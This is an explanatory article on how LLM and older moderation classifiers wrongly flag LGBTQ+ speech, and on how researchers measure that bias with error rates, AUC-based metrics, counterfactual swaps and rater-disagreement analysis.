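# Bias against LGBTQ+ speech in LLM moderation of social-media videos and comments

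## What is an LLM moderation classifier, and what counts as bias against LGBTQ+ speech?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and videos a platform will carry and which it will remove, hide or restrict. Large platforms receive far more material than people could review, so software does much of this work. For years, platforms mainly used small models trained on human-labelled examples of abuse. They are now making more use of large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. An LLM classifier is an LLM that assigns a piece of content a score or a label, such as "offensive".

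The shift to LLM moderation is recent and fast. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools are based on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which relays a Financial Times report, these models have already replaced half of all human review requests at the company, and Meta wants them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reported a similar shift at TikTok.

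How well moderation classifiers work matters particularly to lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ+) people, because their abusers use many of the same words that they use for themselves. A model that relies too heavily on single words will flag the wrong posts.

### One comment and one video

Suppose a viewer writes under a cooking video: "Two dads, zero measuring cups. I love this gay chaos." The platform's software first assembles an input for the model. In the simplest systems, this is only the text of the comment. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe a set-up at Meta in which the prompt combines an instruction, the written policy and the content. Their example prompt also has slots for the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. For the cooking comment,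 the bio might matter because it could show that the writer is gay too, though a model may not make good use of that fact.

The model then returns a label, a score or both. In the Meta set-up, it returns a passage of reasoning, a verdict (violation or no violation) and a probability *p* that the content breaks the policy. The system flags the comment if *p* ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Engineers choose τ by trying values on a batch of labelled examples until they reach an acceptable mix of errors.

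For models that reason before they answer, moving the threshold τ from 0.6 to 0.8 may change very little. The reasoning has often determined the verdict before the model gives it, so the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues got a smoother score by sampling many reasoning passages for the same post and averaging over them.

Platforms respond to a flag in different ways. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation for an older commenting system called Talk, describes the full process. If a comment scores above the default threshold of 0.8, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it stays off the page and goes to a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. A video platform has more options. It can remove a post, recommend it to fewer people, restrict it to adults or send it to a human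 reviewer. Authors will notice a removal, but may never learn that the platform is recommending their video to fewer people.

Suppose a trans woman posts a forty-second video in which she reads out an insult from her inbox and laughs at it. Software first has to convert the video into a form the model accepts, usually a transcript and some still frames. The model in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, for example, accepts text and images but not audio, and its hate and harassment categories apply only to text. It can therefore check the insult against those categories only through the transcript, which leaves out her laughter.

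Large models are slow and expensive, so companies often screen posts like these with a cheaper classifier first. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick the content that its own reasoning model assesses, according to its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as typical, with LLMs kept for grey areas such as sarcasm and complex harassment. An older classifier used this way can carry its bias into the new system. If it flags the word "gay" too readily, the cooking comment goes forward for judgement when a comment about straight parents would not, and the outcome then depends on whether the large model clears it.

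Human reviewers are involved last, if at all. Meta has said that they will keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, which suggests that a single comment is a lower priority for human review. In October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for public comments on how to route content and when to bring in a human reviewer, both of which were still open questions (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

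### Four kinds of model

Trained toxicity classifiers are the oldest of the tools still in use. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Detoxify, an open-source library from the company Unitary, does a similar job with small language models trained on Jigsaw's public datasets. Some of that data has identity labels, which let developers check for errors on comments that mention a particular group. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* lists nine identity labels as used, with one for gay or lesbian people and none for transgender or bisexual people.

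A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety or content policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of several guard models, Chance and Chang (2026) explain that the models differ in what they return. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks text against a fixed list of fourteen hazards and returns a safe or unsafe verdict with a hazard code. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the text and computes the probability of "Yes" against "No" as the answer to whether the text violates that policy. Chance and Chang set the threshold at 0.5. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives three yes-or-no answers: whether a user's request is harmful, whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. WildGuard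 was designed for chatbot conversations, and a comment under a video is neither a request nor a response, so anyone who uses it on social media has to treat "harmful request" as meaning "abusive comment".

A moderation endpoint is a service that scores content sent by a developer. OpenAI's is free and returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories. Its hate category lists gender and sexual orientation among the protected characteristics but does not list gender identity separately. OpenAI tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not to block content automatically, and warns that developers may need to recalibrate when it upgrades the model.

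In *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the model may treat some demographic attributes unfairly because its training data does. To address this, OpenAI used artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", which counted as hateful when the subject was a real group and as safe when it was an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised an earlier version's average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But in the pairs OpenAI describes, the group's name appears only in the hateful sentences. These pairs can teach a model that an insult needs a human target to count as hateful, but not that "lesbian" appears in many harmless sentences.

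The remaining approach is to give a general LLM a policy prompt, which is a set of moderation rules written in ordinary language and supplied with the content. According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), this lets a company change its rules by editing text. However, the prompt's structure and formatting can also affect the output. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between this approach and the guard models, since OpenAI trained it for moderation but the user supplies the policy. In one internal test, an item counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every one of several policies. The larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general model. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

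Perspective API, the most famous tool of this sort, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI has moved on and that demand for a stand-alone tool has fallen, and it will not help users migrate. No single product replaces Perspective. Chance and Chang list OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard among the systems now positioned as successors, but these return different kinds of output. A newspaper that held back comments scoring above 0.8 on Perspective cannot use that threshold with a model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe".

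### Enforcing rules and studying platforms

Platforms use classifiers to enforce their rules, and a wrongful flag gets someone's post removed. Researchers use the same classifiers to label data. For example, a sociologist might collect 200,000 comments under videos by queer creators to find out how many are hateful. If her classifier mistakes reclaimed slurs for hate, no posts are removed, but she will overstate the amount of hate in those comments and count some community members as abusers when they are only talking to each other.

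Thresholds can also differ between the two uses. Studies using Perspective have generally set the toxicity threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, while Talk's default was 0.8. Such a study would therefore count a comment scoring 0.75 as toxic, while a newspaper using Talk's default would publish it immediately.

Labelling errors can also affect enforcement, because companies use LLMs to label the examples that train smaller detectors. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang in which LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 tended to flag abuse too often, and Flan-T5 and OPT-IML too rarely. All four models are old, and newer ones may well err in a different direction, but a small model trained on their labels can still learn their mistakes.

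### The speech at risk

Five kinds of acceptable speech are especially exposed. The examples are invented.

| Kind of speech | Example | What may mislead a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Support | "My son came out as trans last night. I have never been prouder." | An identity term, that is, a word that names a group |
| Self-identification | "I'm a lesbian and I coach the under-tens." | An identity term that also turns up in sexual content |
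| Counter-speech that quotes abuse | "He called us 'filthy d-words' on the train. We kept holding hands." | The insult inside the quotation marks |
| Joking rudeness among friends | "You evil old queen, you borrowed my wig and looked better in it. I hate you." | Hostile wording, with the friendship out of sight |
| Reclaimed slur | "Ten years out and still the loudest f-word at karaoke." | A slur whose force depends on who is writing |

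Some of these are harder to classify than others. Support and self-identification should be easy because the sentence contains everything a reader needs. Joking rudeness is harder. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board, warned in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* in March 2026 that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. A reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use for themselves without contempt, may be impossible to judge from the text alone, because the same words could be abuse if someone outside the group wrote them. Categories also overlap in real posts. The dataset that Chance and Chang used sorts the contexts in which slurs appear into eight types, including quotation, recollection, sarcasm and discussion of the slur itself, and a single post can easily fit two or three of them.

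### Errors and bias

A classifier that flags or passes content can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | The model flags it | The model lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | False positive, or wrongful flag | Correct pass |
| Abusive content | Correct flag | False negative, or missed abuse |

A classifier is biased against LGBTQ+ speech if it flags acceptable LGBTQ+ speech at a higher rate than other acceptable speech. Suppose it flags 80 of 1,000 acceptable comments that support LGBTQ+ people, state an identity or use a reclaimed slur, and 300 of 10,000 other acceptable comments. It makes more mistakes on the other comments, but it is biased against the LGBTQ+ comments because it flags 8% of them and only 3% of the others. These rates exclude abusive comments, so removing a lot of abuse aimed at a group does not count as bias against it.

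Overall accuracy cannot reveal this kind of bias. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta employees who told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI systems often miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't. It also quotes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average while finding 10 percent more violations. Both claims could be true, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy gets worse for a small group, and LGBTQ+ speech is a small part of what Meta handles.

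Whether a flag is wrongful depends on the rule being applied. Under Llama Guard 3's definition of hate, a gay man who cheerfully calls himself the f-slur demeans nobody, so flagging his post is an error. The same flag is correct on a site that bans the word in every use, and his objection there would be to the rule rather than the model. People also disagree about which posts are acceptable, so every error rate depends on whose judgments are treated as correct.

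Missed abuse falls outside this definition of bias, but it harms the same people. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) points out that a system trained only on harassment between a man and a woman may fail to recognise harassment within LGBTQ+ communities. After Meta relaxed its content rules in 2025, the Oversight Board asked it to assess how the changes might harm LGBTQ+ people, including minors, TheWrap reported. If the model stays the same, raising the threshold for flagging content reduces wrongful flags but lets through more abuse, so a trans woman whose video stays up may also see more insults in the comments.

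## How is the bias measured?

Researchers test a model for this bias by running it on comments that people have labelled as acceptable or abusive, then comparing its mistakes across groups. They can use several measures for this comparison, and two measures can rank the same models differently.

| | Acceptable comments | Wrongly flagged | Abusive comments | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
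| LGBTQ+ topics | 1,000 | 120 | 400 | 320 |
| Other topics | 9,000 | 360 | 800 | 640 |
| All | 10,000 | 480 | 1,200 | 960 |

### The false positive rate of a group

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable comments that the model flags. For a group *g*:

FPR(*g*) = wrongful flags in *g* ÷ acceptable comments in *g*

This gives 12% for the LGBTQ+ comments, 4% for the others and 4.8% for all 10,000 together. Each percentage is the chance that the model will flag a comment that breaks no rule, which is what an author would want to know.

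A single error rate can hide large differences between types of comment. Suppose 800 of the acceptable LGBTQ+ comments express support or state an identity, and 200 contain a reclaimed slur. If the model wrongly flags 24 of the 800 and 96 of the 200, the rates are 3% and 48%, and the pooled rate is still 12%. The model wrongly flags the first group slightly less often than comments about unrelated topics such as football, but it flags nearly half of the comments with reclaimed slurs.

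Comparing two groups' rates also depends on two assumptions, set out in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services. The labels must be correct, which is doubtful where people disagree, and the groups must contain a similar share of borderline cases. If the LGBTQ+ comments come mostly from heated arguments and the others mostly from recipe videos, part of the gap between 12% and 4% arises because the LGBTQ+ comments are harder to classify, and even a model with no particular reaction to LGBTQ+ topics would show some of it.

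### Why accuracy and F1 can hide the problem

Accuracy is the share of all comments that the model labels correctly, here 93.6%. F1 is a stricter summary that ignores correct passes. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of abuse that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision in the example is 960 ÷ 1,440, or 67%. Recall is 80%, and F1 is 0.73.

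A second model might catch the same abuse but wrongly flag 48 of the LGBTQ+ comments and 432 of the others, an FPR of 4.8% in both groups. Like the first model, it makes 480 wrongful flags in total, so its accuracy is still 93.6% and its F1 still 0.73. Someone comparing the two models only on accuracy and F1 would have no reason to choose the less biased one.

Calculating accuracy separately for each group reveals bias only sometimes. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok clips and split its results by language. The clips whose language the software could not identify had the highest accuracy of any group, 97.3%, and also the highest false positive rate (FPR), 16.7%. Of those 74 clips, 62 were harmful and 12 were safe. The model caught all the harmful clips and wrongly flagged two of the safe ones, which barely lowered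 its accuracy across all 74. The same could happen with any group whose comments attract a lot of abuse.

### Differences and ratios

The rates of 12% and 4% differ by 8 percentage points, or by a factor of 3. The difference means that the model flags 80 more of the 1,000 acceptable LGBTQ+ comments than it would at the other group's rate. The ratio means that someone who posts an acceptable LGBTQ+ comment is three times as likely to have it flagged as someone who posts an acceptable comment in the other group.

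Earlier work on toxicity mostly used differences. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, lists the false positive equality difference, which sums the absolute gaps between each identity term's FPR and the overall FPR. With only one group, as here, it is 12 − 4.8 = 7.2 points. Because the gaps are absolute values, a model that flags "lesbian" too readily can have the same total as one that flags it too rarely.

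*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios on the grounds that a difference ignores how common the harm is. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the two rates to 0.3% and 0.1%. The difference shrinks to 0.2 percentage points and looks negligible, but the model still flags acceptable LGBTQ+ comments three times as often. On a platform with ten million such comments, that difference amounts to 20,000 additional wrongful flags.

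By contrast, *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends against ratios because they are hard to interpret and react strongly to imbalances in the data. Ratios also depend on which outcome one counts. The model in the example flags 12% of LGBTQ+ comments and 4% of the others, a ratio of 3, but it passes 88% and 96%, a ratio of 0.92, which sounds close to parity. The difference is 8 percentage points whether one counts flagged or passed comments.

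The simplest solution is to publish the share of posts wrongly flagged for each group, as well as the ratio between them. A ratio of 3 could mean that the model wrongly flags 12% of one group's posts and 4% of the other's, or 0.3% and 0.1%. These rates matter to the people posting at least as much as the ratio does.

### The speech suppression score

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, chose a ratio for their audit of five moderation services. They divide a group's FPR by the FPR for the whole dataset:

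speech suppression score(*g*) = FPR(*g*) ÷ FPR(all)

In the example, the ratio is 12 ÷ 4.8 = 2.5, where 1 means parity. Dividing by the overall rate lets the researchers compare strict and lenient services.

The overall rate includes the group's own comments, which brings the score closer to 1, so the score here is 2.5 while the ratio to the other comments is 3. This effect grows with the group's share of the data. If half of the acceptable comments concerned LGBTQ+ topics, a model with the same rates of 12% and 4% would have an overall FPR of 8% and a score of 1.5. Scores are therefore not comparable between datasets in which the group's share differs, even for one model. The score also has an upper limit, because no group's FPR can exceed 100%. A service that wrongly flags half of all acceptable comments cannot score above 2, however unevenly it treats different groups.

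Some services return numerical scores and no flags. For these, Proebsting and colleagues defined a second version. They take each acceptable comment's highest score in any category, such as hate or sexual content, and then compare medians:

speech suppression score(*g*) = median for acceptable comments in *g* ÷ median for all acceptable comments

Suppose the median score is 0.06 for acceptable LGBTQ+ comments and 0.03 for all acceptable comments. The ratio is 2, although both medians are far below a typical threshold. The model in the example passes 88% of acceptable LGBTQ+ comments, so the comment with the median score is one that it passes. The ratio of medians detects generally higher scores but can miss a cluster of very high scores, which belong to the comments that the model flags.

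The two versions of the speech suppression score can give very different results. On one set of template sentences, the same outputs from OpenAI's moderation endpoint gave disability-related text a score of 1.80 by medians and 0.0 by flags, because the typical sentence scored higher than usual but no acceptable sentence was flagged. A score of 1.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

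### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

The FPR depends on the threshold, which each customer of a scoring service can set. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed measures that don't depend on a threshold. These are based on the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random abusive comment scores higher than a random acceptable one. An AUC of 1 means that the model scores every abusive comment above every acceptable one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

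The Jigsaw team then varied where the two comments came from. They call abusive comments "positive", acceptable comments "negative", and everything outside the group the "background".

| Measure | Acceptable comments | Abusive comments | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | LGBTQ+ (1,000) | LGBTQ+ (400) | The model confuses acceptable and abusive comments within the group |
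| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | LGBTQ+ (1,000) | Other (800) | Acceptable LGBTQ+ comments outscore real abuse elsewhere, so wrongful flags are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Other (9,000) | LGBTQ+ (400) | Abuse in LGBTQ+ comments scores below harmless comments elsewhere, so missed abuse is likely |

The example dataset contains 1,000 × 800 = 800,000 pairs for BPSN AUC. If the acceptable LGBTQ+ comment has the lower score in 720,000 of them, the BPSN AUC is 0.90.

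Of the three metrics, BPSN AUC is the most relevant to wrongful flags, and subgroup AUC can miss the problem entirely. An early version of Perspective's toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 on template sentences containing the word "gay", meaning that it almost always scored the toxic ones above the harmless ones. Its BPSN AUC was 0.57, because harmless sentences with "gay" scored about as high as toxic sentences about other groups. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

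An AUC depends only on the order of scores, so it does not change when scores shift but keep their order. In one simulated case from Borkan and colleagues, every score in a group moves up a little, but acceptable and abusive comments stay apart, and the BPSN AUC is still 0.99. To measure such shifts, they added the average equality gap. For acceptable comments, it is one half minus the probability that a random background comment outscores a random comment from the group. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning parity. The small shift produces a gap of 0.42. None of the measures changes when a group's scores are more spread out but have the same average, as long as acceptable and abusive scores do not overlap.

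The larger problem is that platforms use a threshold, which AUC does not take into account. *Lost in Moderation* reports 2024 tests of OpenAI's moderation endpoint on two datasets. The AUC was 87.2% on ToxiGen, which contains a lot of machine-written, indirect hate, and 87.3% on HateXplain, which consists of short, explicit posts. But the FPR was 5.6% on ToxiGen and 41.1% on HateXplain. The share of abuse that the service missed fell from 33.2% to 8.9%, as one would expect if scores on HateXplain were higher across the board. Although the model ranked posts about equally well in both datasets, people writing acceptable posts like those in HateXplain would have been wrongly flagged far more often.

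Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, nevertheless prefer the difference between two groups' AUCs for auditing commercial models from outside, because it covers every threshold a customer might choose. That is a good reason to use it for testing a product before many platforms adopt it, but a weak one for judging a particular platform, where the people posting face one threshold and are affected by the FPR there. With a guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", an auditor has no scores to rank and can calculate only error rates.

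### Swapping one identity term for another

Unlike the measures above, a counterfactual test compares a comment with an edited copy of itself. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) replaced one identity term with another and measured how much the toxicity score changed. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

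If *f*(*x*) is the score for a comment *x*, and *x*′ is a copy with a different term, then:

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all the copies

The same model scored the sentence 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". The gap for the sentence about gay people is 0.78 over these four swaps. The researchers averaged such gaps over a dataset, using a list of 50 identity terms. A strict pass-or-fail version requires that no swap change any score by more than a chosen tolerance ε.

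This design addresses the objection that one group's comments may be harder to classify, because the rest of the sentence stays the same and only the term can explain a change in the result. In the worked example, an auditor could swap the terms in the 120 wrongly flagged LGBTQ+ comments. If 70 of them then pass, the identity term caused those 70 flags. The other 50 need a different explanation, perhaps the word "drag" or a reclaimed slur, which have no straight equivalent to swap in.

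A model with a small gap can still be wrong. One of Garg and colleagues' altered models replaces known identity terms with a single placeholder, so its gap between "gay" and "straight" is zero. It scored both sentences 0.61 and would wrongly flag both at a threshold of 0.5. Taking the absolute value of the gap also hides which group the model penalises. *Lost in Moderation* keeps the sign. It subtracts the score with the marginalised term from the score with the dominant one, so a negative average means that the model penalises the marginalised group.

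Some swaps should change the score. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a post announcing a gay pride march also changes its meaning. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. To limit them, they concentrated on comments that raters had labelled non-toxic and measured the gaps on comments of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words). These restrictions make the results easier to interpret but the test less like real conversation.

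A model can pass this test and still have unequal error rates, or the reverse, because real comments about gay and straight people differ in more than one word. Overall performance also doesn't show how well a model does on the test. Across the models that Garg and colleagues trained, the average gap on non-toxic comments ranged from zero to 0.140, while the overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964.

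### Which measure answers which question?

| Question | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the model to flag an acceptable LGBTQ+ comment? | Group FPR at the threshold in use | 12% |
| How many extra wrongful flags does the group receive? | Difference between FPRs | 8 points, or 80 comments in 1,000 |
| How much greater is the risk than for other authors? | Ratio of the two FPRs | 3 |
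| Which service or group fares worst on one dataset? | Speech suppression score, flag version | 2.5 |
| Could a single threshold separate abuse from acceptable speech in every group? | Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC | Requires the model's scores |
| Does the identity term itself raise the score? | Counterfactual gap | Requires edited copies |

To show that a particular platform wrongly removes LGBTQ+ speech, researchers need the first of these, measured at the platform's own threshold. Outside researchers rarely know that threshold, so they often report one of the others.

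### Sampling error

An audit tests a sample, so its 12% is an estimate. A rough 95% interval for a rate *r* measured on *n* acceptable comments is:

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

With 1,000 acceptable LGBTQ+ comments, the interval runs from about 10% to 14%. With 100, it runs from about 6% to 18%. Ratios are less stable. On the full dataset, the ratio of 3 has an interval of roughly 2.5 to 3.6. On a dataset one tenth the size with the same rates, the interval is 1.6 to 5.6, so the bias could be modest or very large.

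The *n* in this formula is often much smaller than the full dataset. Subasi and Chudziak had 790 clips, but their largest FPR gap, 8 points, came from 2 wrongful flags among 12 acceptable clips versus 4 among 46. Using a method better suited to small samples, they got intervals of 5% to 45% for the first rate and 3% to 20% for the second. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. This doesn't show that the classifier is fair, because by their estimate a test this small would detect a real gap of this size only about 11% of the time.

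Auditors can work out in advance how many comments they need. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. For a gap between two FPRs, with half the sample from each group, it becomes:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (*V*₁ + *V*₂) ÷ gap²

Here *V* is FPR × (1 − FPR), divided by the share of the group's comments that are acceptable. The division is needed because abusive comments take up places in the sample but aren't used to calculate the FPR. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. To detect the example's gap between FPRs of 12% and 4%, an auditor needs about 465 comments in total. Detecting a gap between 6% and 4% takes about 4,700. An audit with a few hundred comments can therefore find a large bias, but it can reveal little about whether a fairly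 good model is still slightly unfair.

Choosing comments carefully can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Hartmann and colleagues train two stand-in models that both match the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. They then query the real model on the comments where the stand-ins disagree most. On comments from news sites, this method took 144 queries to estimate an AUC gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. However, they had deliberately biased the audited model, which made the test easier. The reduction was smaller, from 1,748 queries to 340, with GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that they asked to identify professions from biographies. The method also assumes that the auditor already has a pool of labelled comments, and good labels are usually scarcer than queries.

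None of these intervals accounts for labeling errors. If raters mistakenly marked fifty abusive comments as acceptable, a larger sample with the same kind of mistake would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

### Why equal error rates and equally reliable flags conflict

Comments that mention LGBTQ+ people are abusive more often than most. In the dataset of 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues released, raters marked 8% of all comments as toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people and 21% of those that mention transgender people. Raters' own attitudes may have affected those figures, but a large difference is plausible. Similarly, in the worked example, 29% of the LGBTQ+ comments are abusive, compared with 8% of the others.

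This creates a conflict between two reasonable ideas of fairness. One is that the model should make errors at the same rate in each group, and the other is that its output should mean the same thing in each group. For flags, the second idea is called predictive parity and requires equal precision. For scores, it is called calibration and requires, for example, that about 70% of the comments that score 0.7 be abusive, whichever group they concern.

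In the example, the model wrongly flags acceptable LGBTQ+ comments at three times the rate of other acceptable comments. Yet its precision is higher on LGBTQ+ comments, where 320 of 440 flags are correct (73%), than on other comments, where 640 of 1,000 are correct (64%). A moderator who sees only flagged comments would therefore find the model more reliable on LGBTQ+ topics, and might even think it too lenient there.

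Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the equation behind this. She was studying a dispute over software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists had found higher false positive rates for Black defendants, and the company had replied that its high-risk label was equally accurate for both races. Both were right. In moderation terms, let *p* be the share of a group's comments that are abusive, PPV the precision, and FNR the share of abuse that the model misses. Then:

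FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of *p*, their FPRs must differ. Suppose an engineer wanted flags on LGBTQ+ comments to be correct 64% of the time, as they are on other comments, while still catching 80% of the abuse. The equation gives an FPR of 18% for LGBTQ+ comments and 4% for the rest. The model would wrongly flag 180 LGBTQ+ comments, compared with 120 now.

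Better models reduce this conflict but don't change the ratio between the two groups' FPRs. If precision rose to 95% in both groups, with the same share of abuse caught, the FPRs would fall to 1.7% and 0.4%. Their ratio would still be 4.5, because it depends only on how common abuse is in each group. A report would therefore show great progress if it measured bias as the difference between the FPRs, but none if it used their ratio.

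*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. It considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for both groups' abusive items, and the same average score for both groups' acceptable items. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal rates of abuse or the model predicts perfectly.

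The reason is algebraic. Let *p* be the share of a group's comments that are abusive, *x* the average score of its abusive comments, and *y* the average score of its acceptable ones. In a calibrated model, the group's average score equals *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *y* ÷ (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal rates of abuse or nearly perfect prediction.

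A company can therefore truthfully report that its scores are calibrated across groups while an auditor truthfully reports that the company wrongly flags LGBTQ+ speech more often. A platform can instead aim for equal FPRs and let precision differ. If the FPR were 4% in both groups and the same abuse were caught, flags would be right 89% of the time on LGBTQ+ comments and 64% on the others. For wrongful flags, this seems the better choice, because unequal FPRs harm people who have broken no rule. Raising the threshold alone would miss more abuse, so the platform would need a model that better separates abusive comments from acceptable ones.

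## Who decides whether a post is offensive?

Every false positive rate (FPR) depends on human labels that separate acceptable posts from abusive ones. Researchers call these labels the ground truth, although the people who assign them often disagree.

### Crowdworkers and majority votes

Researchers usually hire crowdworkers to judge posts, and the crowdworkers see little besides the text. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, almost 9,000 people rated the news-site comments that Borkan and colleagues released, and most comments had three to ten raters. Developers can train a model on the share of raters who called a comment toxic. If seven out of ten did, the model learns to predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic.

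More often, the majority decides. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists 48 that settle disagreements by majority vote. One of them is HateXplain, in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Majority voting gives a post the same label whether the vote was two to one or unanimous.

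The result of such a vote depends partly on luck. If 30% of readers would flag a post, at least two of three randomly chosen raters will flag it about 22% of the time. The vote also favours whichever group supplies most of the raters. If one rater in ten is LGBTQ+, 73% of posts will have no LGBTQ+ rater among their three, and only 3% will have two or more. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warned that majority votes can leave minority views out of the data, and cited earlier work in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech.

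Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) said that raters who don't know queer culture may label content such as drag performances or discussions of queer health as harmful while passing equivalent heterosexual content. The participants also considered the choice between "harmful" and "not harmful" too crude for material whose meaning depends on its cultural setting.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how much disagreement is hidden when raters' votes are combined into one label. They imagined a classifier that predicts every combined label in Jigsaw's toxicity data correctly, and scored it against individual raters' labels. To avoid counting accidental errors as disagreement, they first estimated how often raters contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. The imagined classifier's AUC was only 0.73,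 whereas real models had reached 0.95 against the combined labels.

HateXplain offers another way to tell careless raters from those who really disagree, because its raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some raters labeled "hate speech" and others labeled "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had apparently noticed the same things but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate speech.

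A dispute over whether a post is "offensive" or "hate speech" often doesn't affect the false positive rate, because neither label makes the post acceptable. Such disputes account for 43% of the disagreements in HateXplain's test set. In the other 57%, at least one rater chose "normal" and at least one did not. How those disagreements are resolved can change which posts count as acceptable, and therefore the false positive rate.

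### Does it matter who the rater is?

One possible remedy is to ask the people the comments are about. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: LGBTQ, African American, and a control pool who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, a third of them chosen for mentioning LGBTQ people.

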